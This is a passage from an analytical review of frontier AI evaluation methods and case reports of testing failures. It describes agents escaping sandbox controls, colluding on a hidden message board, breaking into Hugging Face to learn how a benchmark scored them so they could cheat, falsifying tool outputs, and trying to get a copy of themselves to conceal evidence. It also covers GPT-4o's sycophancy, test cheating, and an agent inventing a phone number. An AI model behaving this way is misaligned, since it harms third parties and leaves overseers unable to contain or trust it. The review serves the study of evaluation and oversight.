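Hints can also save rollouts when a team only wants to compare weak models. One rollout per problem with truncation ranked the seven near-zero models about as well as five ordinary rollouts per problem on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam. For agents, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there. This would suit capture-the-flag tasks with a known solution, but not tasks that nobody has solved, because there would be no successful attempt to replay.

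### The best that a given amount of compute has achieved

Hinted forecasts compare models trained in similar ways, but developers train models in many different ways after pretraining, and two models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimate a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They fit this boundary as an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, using about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models on six benchmarks and more than 2,000 new ones.

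They fitted the curve to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The share above the boundary could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 4%, up to twice the predicted 2%. An evaluator looking for emerging capabilities would be most interested in the models above the boundary.

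Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems (MATH Level 5) rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. A forecast based only on compute would have missed this increase, because it came from better training methods.

The boundary is expensive to estimate because it requires running thousands of models. Zhang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing which ones to run:

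1. Fit a rough first curve and group the candidate models into bins by pretraining compute.
2. For any possible selection, calculate how uncertain the curve would be at the middle of each bin, and average over the bins. Statisticians call a selection that minimises this average "I-optimal".
3. Add a bonus for having models in every bin, proportional to the sum of ln(number of selected models in the bin). A second model in a bin adds 0.69 to this sum, while a 21st adds only 0.05.
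4. Add models one at a time, each time taking the one that improves the combined score most per unit of cost, until the budget runs out. The cost of running a model is assumed to be proportional to its number of parameters.

The uncertainty in step 2 at compute level z is

v(z) = j(z)ᵀ M⁻¹ j(z)

where j(z) lists how far the curve at z would move if each of its four parameters changed slightly, and M is the sum of j jᵀ over the selected models. A model is informative if it lies where the curve is sensitive to parameters that the other selected models leave uncertain. The calculation needs the candidates' compute and size but not their scores, so a team can do it before running them.

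With about 20% of the full budget, the rule gave nearly the same boundaries as running every model, and on two benchmarks 5% was enough. The budget is measured in parameters, so 20% of it can cover much more than 20% of the models if many are small.

The savings apply to surveys of the field, such as when a regulator wants to know how much compute models usually need to reach a certain score. They don't reduce the testing that a new frontier model needs. A rule that selects models without considering their scores can also miss the one model with an unusual ability. Zhang and colleagues checked later models only within the range of compute they had already fitted, so they didn't test whether the curve predicts the scores of models larger than any before.

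### Long agent runs from short ones

AISI may have to use shorter runs to predict what agents would do with more than 50 million tokens. One benchmark's growth curve is a poor guide to another's, since McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from extra tokens that ranged from almost nothing to about 12 points.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, fit a separate curve for each category of task. Their agents worked on research and engineering tasks for up to 12 hours or until a set budget ran out. The best score so far, s, as a fraction of the maximum, follows

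s / (1 − s) = k × (t / t₀)^κ

where t is the time spent, t₀ is the time of the first measurement, and k sets the starting score. Each doubling of time multiplies the left side by 2^κ. If κ is 0.5, a model that scores 40% would reach about 49% after twice as long. Zheng and colleagues estimate k and κ from the agents' early scores and the models' results on 29 other benchmarks.

Forecasts based on roughly the first 60% to 67% of the period predicted the average score in each category for the remainder with a typical error of 2.31 points. Assuming no further progress gave an error of 3.10, and fitting a separate curve for each model gave 2.52, so the other benchmarks helped only a little.

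They also used their forecasts to decide when to stop a run. At each checkpoint, the software predicts the gain from the next interval and from all the remaining time, and continues the run if either gain is worth the cost. In replays of recorded runs, this saved about a third of the time and lost 2.4% of the final score on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other.

Such a small average loss is acceptable for ranking agents but less so for finding missed capabilities. The share of models that were still improving fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last, so the late gains came from fewer models. A stopping rule tuned to the average could cut off a run that was about to succeed. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops a run once a classifier trained on other agents predicts success or failure with high confidence. In tests that left out one agent at a time, this largely preserved the agents' scores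 and rankings. But an agent with a new ability may succeed in a way that looked like failure in earlier agents, so a team should let a random share of the runs it expects to fail continue to the end.

Forecasting a single run from its beginning seems very hard. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasters the first 5% to 20% of a research agent's run. None, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did better than assuming the score would stay where it was. Agents' scores tend to stay flat for long stretches and then jump, and the models predicted gains that did not happen.

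Several runs of the same task were more informative. From the first 20% of every run, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 100 tasks by how much the median score would still rise, and its ranking correlated at 0.72 with the true one. The best simpler method reached 0.54. On tasks with enough runs to compare, the correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. An evaluator could therefore run the first 20% of eight runs on each task, equivalent to 1.6 full runs, and extend them on the tasks with the largest predicted improvement. But the forecast is of the median score, which wouldn't change if a capability appeared in only one run in eight.

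### How far ahead researchers have tested

The forecasts reach very different distances, and the longest ones are for the simplest tasks:

| Forecast | Measured on | Checked against | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query (Jones and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 queries | 10,000 to 90,000 queries | Up to 900 times as many queries |
| Worst query (Angell and colleagues) | About 2,300 rewordings | About 5,400 rewordings | 2.3 times as many queries |
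| Score of a stronger model (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Models up to 10²⁰ FLOP | A model of 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times the compute |
| Capability boundary (Zhang and colleagues) | Models from one period | Models from the next, within the same range of compute | About three months |
| Category average for agents (Zheng and colleagues) | The first 60% to 67% of the time | The full time | 1.5 to 1.7 times as long |
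| Median of an agent's runs on a task (Zhao and colleagues) | The first 20% of each run | The full run | 5 times as long |

A developer that tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion would have to extend the line by a factor of a million, over 1,000 times further than Jones and colleagues could check. They expect the method to work at that scale because the graph is logarithmic, so a million-fold increase is only about twice as long on it as a 900-fold one. That is reasonable if the line stays straight, but a rare trick missing from the test queries becomes more likely to appear as the number of queries grows.

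For agents, forecasts have been tested over shorter ranges than evaluators need. To forecast the first completions of AISI's corporate network, a team with a budget of 10 million tokens would have had to extrapolate by a factor of at least three. Zhao and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of five, but at that range they could predict only medians, not single runs such as a first completion.

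## Trials of automated and open-ended search for unlisted capabilities

Forecasts and fixed test suites can only cover abilities that someone has already named. Some researchers therefore let AI models propose the tests. Others compare a new model with its predecessor, or watch an agent work through a few long, realistic tasks.

### A model that invents tests for another model

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that proposes tests the scientist and the model that takes them the subject. One model can play both roles. Their method, ACD, keeps an archive of tasks that starts with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. It then repeats five steps:

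1. The software shows the scientist a random selection of tasks from the archive.
2. The scientist proposes a new task family, a group of tasks that test the same ability, and writes the instructions and scoring as Python code. A program scores tasks with one right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
3. The scientist looks for errors in its code, sees how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjusts the difficulty.
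4. The software finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist discards the new family unless it is "interestingly new" compared with them.
5. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. The archive records a capability if it consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from logic puzzles and programming to legal texts. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. At about $0.10 per task, the run cost at most about $500. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end, compared with an average of 27% over the run, so the search was far from exhausted.

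Lu and colleagues then asked people recruited online to check the results. These participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.86. F1 is 1 when the automated scoring passes exactly the answers that people pass, and it falls when the scoring wrongly passes or wrongly fails an answer. The automated scoring was slightly too generous, and it agreed least with people on tasks they rated very difficult. Some of those disagreements may be human errors, since the participants may have struggled with these tasks too.

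The survey measured how often ACD's findings were right, but not what share of GPT-4o's abilities ACD had found. To measure that share, researchers would need something like Kaur's positive control, using a known ability that they keep hidden from the scientist model.

### Choosing the next capability to test

A search that lists hundreds of capabilities creates a new capacity problem, because testing them all costs money. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) addresses this with a method called ACE, in which a strong model divides a field into capabilities and writes tasks for each one. In mathematics, it produced 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks, which covered 94% of the skills Wikipedia lists for the field.

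ACE places each capability on a map, with similar descriptions close together. It tests a few and predicts the scores of the others using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes that neighbours on the map have similar scores. In a common version, the correlation between two capabilities at distance d is

exp(−d² / 2l²)

where l sets how quickly the similarity fades. If a team measures one capability exactly, the share of the original variance that remains for another is 1 − exp(−d² / l²). That is 22% at a distance of half of l and 98% at twice l. The software can next test the capability with the most remaining variance, or the one whose result would most reduce the variance across the whole map. In a trial on 78 mathematical capabilities of OpenAI's o3-mini, both rules reduced the prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced the uncertainty faster.

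ACE tested fewer than half of the capabilities, and its scores came within a root-mean-square error of 0.01 of those from exhaustive testing. This would save about 5,900 of the 11,800 tasks if capabilities have similar numbers of tasks. But with an error of 0.01 across 433 capabilities, the predicted score for one capability could still be off by about 20 percentage points if all the others are exact.

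The variance formula also contains no scores, so a surprisingly high score does not affect which capability ACE tests next unless the team re-estimates l during testing. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* suggests finding a model's strengths with a different rule, one that favours capabilities with a high predicted score, high uncertainty or both. This rule looks better for detecting emerging capabilities, since a surprising success would lead to more tests nearby. Both rules can choose only among capabilities already on the map, although the paper proposes generating new ones during the search.

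### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built "diffing agents", which search for differences between two models. Each agent writes its own prompts, requests up to five answers at a time from both models, and has ten turns to form and test a hypothesis. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

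The researchers ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the three most interesting findings. Many concerned style. For example, Gemini 3 Pro added emojis to enthusiastic texts where Gemini 2.5 Pro used capitals and exclamation marks. But one finding was a new ability that nobody had told the agent to test for. Gemini 3 Flash could write natural sentences of an exact length, such as 41 characters, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the target.

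To test the method, the researchers gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden rule, such as replying in French to any prompt under 30 words. The agent often found the odd behaviour but was worse at identifying its trigger. For subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, it almost always did better than an agent that saw only one model. It also reported few differences between two copies of the same model. Rare behaviour is harder to find with so few answers per prompt.

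The agent failed a more realistic test, in which it compared Google's small Gemma 2 model with a version trained to assume that its user is female. It found several differences that seemed real, including shorter answers with less formatting, but missed the one the training was meant to produce. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, which the training had also changed in more noticeable ways. A new frontier model also differs from its predecessor in many noticeable ways, so an evaluator should expect the same difficulty.

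Another approach compares models' internals. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes software that identifies which internal features two models share and which only one has. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. Researchers then strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes. One feature, found only in a Chinese model, controlled whether the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search found this feature in all five runs, and found a feature for "American exceptionalism" in a Meta model in four. But a single comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which may matter for safety. Anthropic applied the tool only to small open-weight models and suggests using it to compare successive versions of a model.

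Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes exaggerating the change instead. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The method combines the logits from before and after post-training:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

Suppose training raises the odds of a harmful token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 100. If α is 1 and there is only one alternative token, the amplified odds rise by another factor of 100, to 1 in 10. A few dozen samples would then probably reveal a change that would otherwise take thousands to find. Users don't get the amplified model, so evaluators would still have to estimate how often the unamplified model behaves this way, perhaps with the weighting method that Angell and colleagues used.

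External evaluators rarely have access to a model's internals or logits, but this may not limit them much. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that using a language model to describe the differences between models' ordinary answers worked about as well as a method based on internal features, and its descriptions were usually more general.

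### Checking what the machines produce

Automated search generates test ideas cheaply, so the labour of checking the results becomes the bottleneck. If a person spent five minutes on each of ACD's 1,330 tasks, the review would take about 111 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would cost about $5,500, more than ten times the cost of the search.

Automated scoring can't fully replace this work. One example that Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning is doubtful. The task describes an object from the front, the side and above. Taken literally, the front view is 7 units tall (a 4-unit square under a 3-unit triangle), but the side view is only 5. GPT-4o answered that the object was a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5. A block under the pyramid could account for the other 2 units, but GPT-4o didn't mention one.

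Newer models are better judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers and collected about 541,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better, GPT-4o chose the better answer 67% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 96% of the time. But a model that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which compares judges with human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench.

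Raw agreement also includes lucky guesses. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On MT-Bench, the best judge had a raw agreement of 84.9% but a κ of only 0.51. Raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the cause, explains only part of this gap. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be a third and the best judge's κ would be 0.77. With two, κ would be 0.70. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ seems to include them. The judges are therefore less reliable than the raw figure suggests, but much of the gap probably comes from how they handle ties.

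Repeating a comparison with the same judge won't expose a constant bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, yet it chose the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons. ACD's judge grades one answer at a time, so position can't bias its scores, but if they are too high, they will probably be too high on every repeat. Norman and colleagues switched off the judges' step-by-step reasoning, so their results may understate what the same models can do with reasoning on.

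Even a small error rate in judging matters when real discoveries are rare. Suppose a model fails 400 tasks and the judge wrongly passes 5% of them, creating 20 false successes. If the search also found 10 new abilities, two thirds of the apparent discoveries would be false. The problem is smaller in fields where answers are easy to verify. When people checked 180 of ACE's mathematics problems, 158 of the 159 that the automated checker had approved were correct. The checker had also rejected 14 sound problems.

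Duplicate tasks add to the work. ACD's 1,330 tasks average 53 per group, so they represent far fewer separate abilities, and ACE's reviewers noticed that many tasks for the same capability were alike. A stricter filter would help, but it might also discard a longer version of an old task because the two descriptions are nearly the same. A model that could manage 5 steps and can now manage 20 may have gained an important ability.

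The search also misses abilities for which the scientist model generates no tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, ACD produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, including topics that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar sets of tasks. Adding a different scientist is therefore a better way to widen the search than running the same one again, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several. Different scientists trained on much the same text may still miss the same abilities.

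The gap is likely to be largest for a new frontier model. An older scientist may be unable to write or grade tasks that only the new model can solve, and a new model that tests itself is limited by its own blind spots. ACD has also been tried only on text tasks with a single answer, with the scientist instructed not to use the internet or the file system. It cannot find abilities that appear only after hours of work with tools.

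### A few long tasks in the real world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend going deep instead. In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually with real websites, customers or software. People may remove obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability in question, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots). They then study the transcript in detail. The paper reviews ten earlier cases:

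| Case | Time and cost | What the agents achieved | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Pokémon | Weeks; cost undisclosed | Made progress in the story | Stuck in one place for about 80 hours |
| AI Village, several agents with open-ended goals | Months; about $50,000 a year | Built word games and started a newsletter | Invented facts and repeated useless steps |
| Project Vend, running a small shop | Weeks; cost undisclosed | A weekly profit in the second phase | People talked the agent into giving away stock |
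| Web browser | 1 week; $10,000 to $50,000 | Displayed real websites | Far from production quality |
| C compiler | 2 weeks; about $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel | At about 100,000 lines, fixes broke working parts |
| Office tasks at Epoch AI | Hours; subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month | Partly copied a web tool and moved an article to another site | Failed at basic steps on screen and made up data |
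| Design software | About 25 hours; about $200 | Followed a long plan | No independent check |
| Rebuilding the Next.js web framework | About 1 week; $1,100 | Covered 94% of its functions | Relied on existing tests and components |
| Training a neural network to work as a computer | Hours to days; subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month | Succeeded with human guidance | Cheated when working alone |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | Days; under $100 | Ran about 100 experiments overnight | Small gains, with no account of why changes worked |

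Kapoor and colleagues added their own case by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent already had the login details it couldn't find.

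The transcript contained behaviour that a pass/fail score would have missed. When a form required a phone number, the agent made one up. Building and submitting the app cost $25, but repeatedly checking on Apple's review cost about $975. Partway through, the agent also cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3, without being asked, by handing the checks to helper agents and shortening its notes. Nobody had listed either behaviour for testing, so open-world evaluations can reveal unlisted abilities even though people choose the task.

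A single success establishes that an ability exists, provided that the records show what the agent did and what people did for it. It is weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds on its only attempt, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 5%, because a rate below that would produce a success less than one time in 20. Selective publication weakens this bound, because teams that tried the same task and failed may not have reported their attempts.

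A test with one app can't show how common an ability is across other kinds of work. It also didn't show how the agent would deal with a rejection, because Apple raised no substantive objections. A few runs can't rank models reliably either, because two runs of the same model may differ more than runs of two different models.

A model's success with human help is good evidence about misuse, because a criminal could give the same help, such as solving a CAPTCHA or restarting a crashed program. It is weaker evidence that a model could act on its own against its developer's wishes, because nobody would be there to help.

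These evaluations are hard to fit into a pre-release window. The app took ten days, mostly waiting in Apple's queue, and setup took another eight hours of staff time. For the same $1,000, ACD could create about 10,000 short tasks, though someone would have to check them.

Repeating only the cheap part of a long task would give some evidence of reliability. Before the real run, the researchers did two dry runs that stopped before submitting the app. Ten such runs would cost about $250 if each cost as much as the final build. If all ten succeeded, the lower bound on the success rate for everything before submission would rise from 5% to 74%.

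## Case reports of what testing missed

Trials of automated search show what a method can find under controlled conditions. Case reports describe real evaluations whose conclusions later turned out to be wrong or incomplete. The detailed ones make it possible to separate four problems that can look alike from outside:

- a missed capability;
- a missed tendency, something the model does without any instruction to do it but which its tests failed to show;
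- an ignored warning, which someone noticed in time but which did not change the decision;
- a faulty test environment, in which broken tasks, poor scoring or weak containment distort the results or cause harm directly.

Limited capacity can contribute to all four, but so can other factors. One way to tell whether it did is to ask if more of the same testing would have changed the outcome.

### Naptime: a test that models seemed to fail

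*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite of security tests developed at Meta. Some tasks gave a model a flawed program and asked for an input that would exploit the flaw. The models did badly, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

Two researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown software flaws, doubted that the format was fair. The model received the whole program at once and had to reply with a single answer, without writing out any reasoning. A human expert would try something, see what happened and adjust. Glazunov and Brand (2024) therefore built Naptime, a scaffold that let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the software checked the result automatically. They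 ran four models in both setups on "buffer overflow" tasks, where a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. A full solution scores 1 and a partial one 0.5:

| Model | Original format, 1 attempt | Original format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
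| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Glazunov and Brand's headline figure, a gain of up to 20 times from the 0.05 that Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo to 1.00, combines the effects of better tools and more attempts. In the table, twenty attempts in the original format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to only 0.20, while the tools raised it to 0.71 in a single attempt. Every success in the original format was a partial solution, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at about 0.5 however often they repeated the test. The probability of a full solution, p in the formula (1 − p)^n, was close to zero.

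The two weaker models gained little from the tools at first, but the prompt had not told them to look for a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling them to, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. An evaluator who left out that sentence could easily have attributed the low score to the model's limited ability.

Results on a second group of tasks, about memory corruption, are less clear. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but a more reliable way of detecting crashes had already doubled its single-attempt score to 0.32, and the tools added only 0.04 more. Many of the tasks also had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score of 0.76 fell to 0.55.

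Naptime is a good example of a capability missed mainly because of poor elicitation, which more attempts would not have fixed. Capacity mattered only in that expert labour is scarce, since Project Zero had been working on such software since mid-2023. Meta's broader conclusion may still have been right at the time, as Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could help much in security researchers' daily work.

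### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that scores on fixed sets of questions generally looked good before release. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk, was researching related problems and discouraged sycophancy in its published guidelines for model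 behaviour.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. Adding more users would have made the results more precise without correcting this bias.

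The test that needed the fewest resources did give a warning. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model and look for anything the formal tests might miss. Some said this version felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI considered holding the update back but decided that the positive user data outweighed a few subjective impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

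In this episode, OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy, and the company overruled a warning. OpenAI mentions no shortage of time, computing or staff, and a set of test conversations for flattery would have needed few resources compared with a long cyber evaluation. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when quantitative results look good. How well blocking launches this way works depends on how often testers have misgivings about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI doesn't report.

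### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in real software. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared internal server, although OpenAI meant them to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored them so that they could cheat. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release,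 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

There had been signs of trouble for weeks. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from a training run that should have had no access | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
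| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared server during an ExploitGym run | An alert led staff to the agents' messages; the on-call team advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | Took the server offline, found that agents had compromised it, closed the known routes and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Found a new route to the internet | Had restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |
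| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained wider access to OpenAI's own systems | Followed up a new alert, linked the agents to the breach and stopped ExploitGym |

### What earlier tests had and had not shown

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) concluded that Sol could find software flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. The breach doesn't contradict this, because a different model did most of the work and the Sol agents could use what others had posted. One Sol agent, for example, ran code on a Hugging Face machine by reproducing an exploit that another agent had found.

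Wijk and colleagues think that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Testing one agent at a time can't show what hundreds can do together, so the incident points to a gap in test coverage. It is weaker evidence that testing missed a capability in either model, because Wijk and colleagues didn't test how far one agent could get alone.

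Tests had already shown part of the tendency. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. But OpenAI did not create a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it until after the incident. In early experiments with this test, the instructions and scaffold that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the behaviour more than 100-fold.

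A difference this large affects which version of a model evaluators need to test. Suppose an agent attacks its surroundings in 10% of rollouts with the bare research setup and in 0.1% with the product setup. A hundred rollouts would almost certainly reveal the tendency in the research setup but miss it 90% of the time in the product setup. A developer that tests only the product setup could therefore overlook a danger in the research setup it uses internally.

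### Impossible tasks and ignored alerts

The benchmark was partly broken. In OpenAI's runs, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues explain that an agent with an impossible task tends to search widely for a way to cheat, and here the agents' search led them to the shared server.

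The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If the same share applies to tasks, 269 to 359 of them are impossible, yet only 198 had never produced a correct answer. The estimate may be too high, or some models may have found the right answer by a forbidden route. OpenAI's scoring would have accepted such answers because it didn't check how an agent got them, which could make a model look more capable than it was.

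OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer. AISI's experiments showed that larger budgets reveal more of what a model can do, but here they also gave agents more time to look for ways around the rules. Training had made agents more likely to do this. In old training runs, OpenAI found that models had earned rewards for getting around missing tools, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on.

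Even so, OpenAI had several chances to stop. The on-call team knew about the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not see its importance when they dealt with the outage a week later. They treated the outage as a security problem, so they closed the routes that the agents had used, but the models still tended to look for new ones.

A shortage of rollouts does not appear to explain any of this, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Axios mentioned the breach in its article on evaluators who get too little time and computing power, but those evaluators were mostly outside testers, and nothing in OpenAI's or Wijk and colleagues' account suggests that giving them more access would have prevented the breach.

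The scarce resource may have been the capacity to read transcripts. OpenAI had focused its automated monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for. Reading in depth is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free API credits on some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that price, 20,000 transcripts would cost about $6 million, although a monitor that only raises alarms should cost much less.

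The incident therefore resulted mainly from a faulty test environment, a tendency that OpenAI had only partly measured, and warnings that it failed to act on. Limited capacity to read transcripts may have contributed, but neither OpenAI nor its outside investigators say so.

### A useful warning from a failed measurement

On 26 June, 11 days before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations, METR published the results of its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model on its standard scaffold, and this cheating spoiled the time-horizon estimate. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

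A fairly ordinary capability test had thus given timely evidence that the model exploited its test environment, and the incident reports added signs of concealment. METR called the findings reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report this behaviour, it would probably also detect worse behaviour. This argument relied partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments, but the trouble in July came from research runs, which were less closely monitored. METR did warn that later models might learn to evade detection, and that pre-release testing can't rule this out.

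Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found Sol's outputs mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5's did. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them but mentioned them less often, so there was already reason to be careful with overt signs of test awareness.

METR could not fairly have been expected to foresee the breach. It had tested Sol, which powered only about one in 20 of the agents involved, and cheating on a software task is very different from attacking another company. The attack surprised one of the outside investigators, who wrote about it afterwards in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. However, METR's findings gave reason to check the containment and the tasks before running similar models for days at a time.

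### How far case reports can be trusted

Developers control much of the evidence in case reports. OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of the GPT-4o tests. For the Hugging Face incident, it set the dates that the outside investigators could examine and could remove non-public information. The investigation did not cover the causes in training, the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls.

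A case report can have sampling bias of its own. The first 285 or so transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received came from a search for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later gave them a broader set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. In this set, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. But the transcripts can't show how many agents with impossible tasks never looked for a way to cheat, because those agents were not in the sample.

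The investigators also had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on AI agents that made mistakes, including one that overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart. At least 96 transcripts contained tool outputs that the agents had falsified. The falsified outputs that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the team couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

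Establishing why an incident occurred takes longer than establishing what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, while Wijk and colleagues had six days.

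Even a perfect set of case reports wouldn't show how often evaluations fail. Three published failures could be three of four or three of 400. If a test leads a developer to fix a model quietly, there is no incident to investigate, and a missed capability that nobody discovers goes unreported. Two of the three failures here happened at OpenAI, but that may only mean that OpenAI published more about its failures than other developers did.

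## How developers, evaluators and regulators decide what to test first

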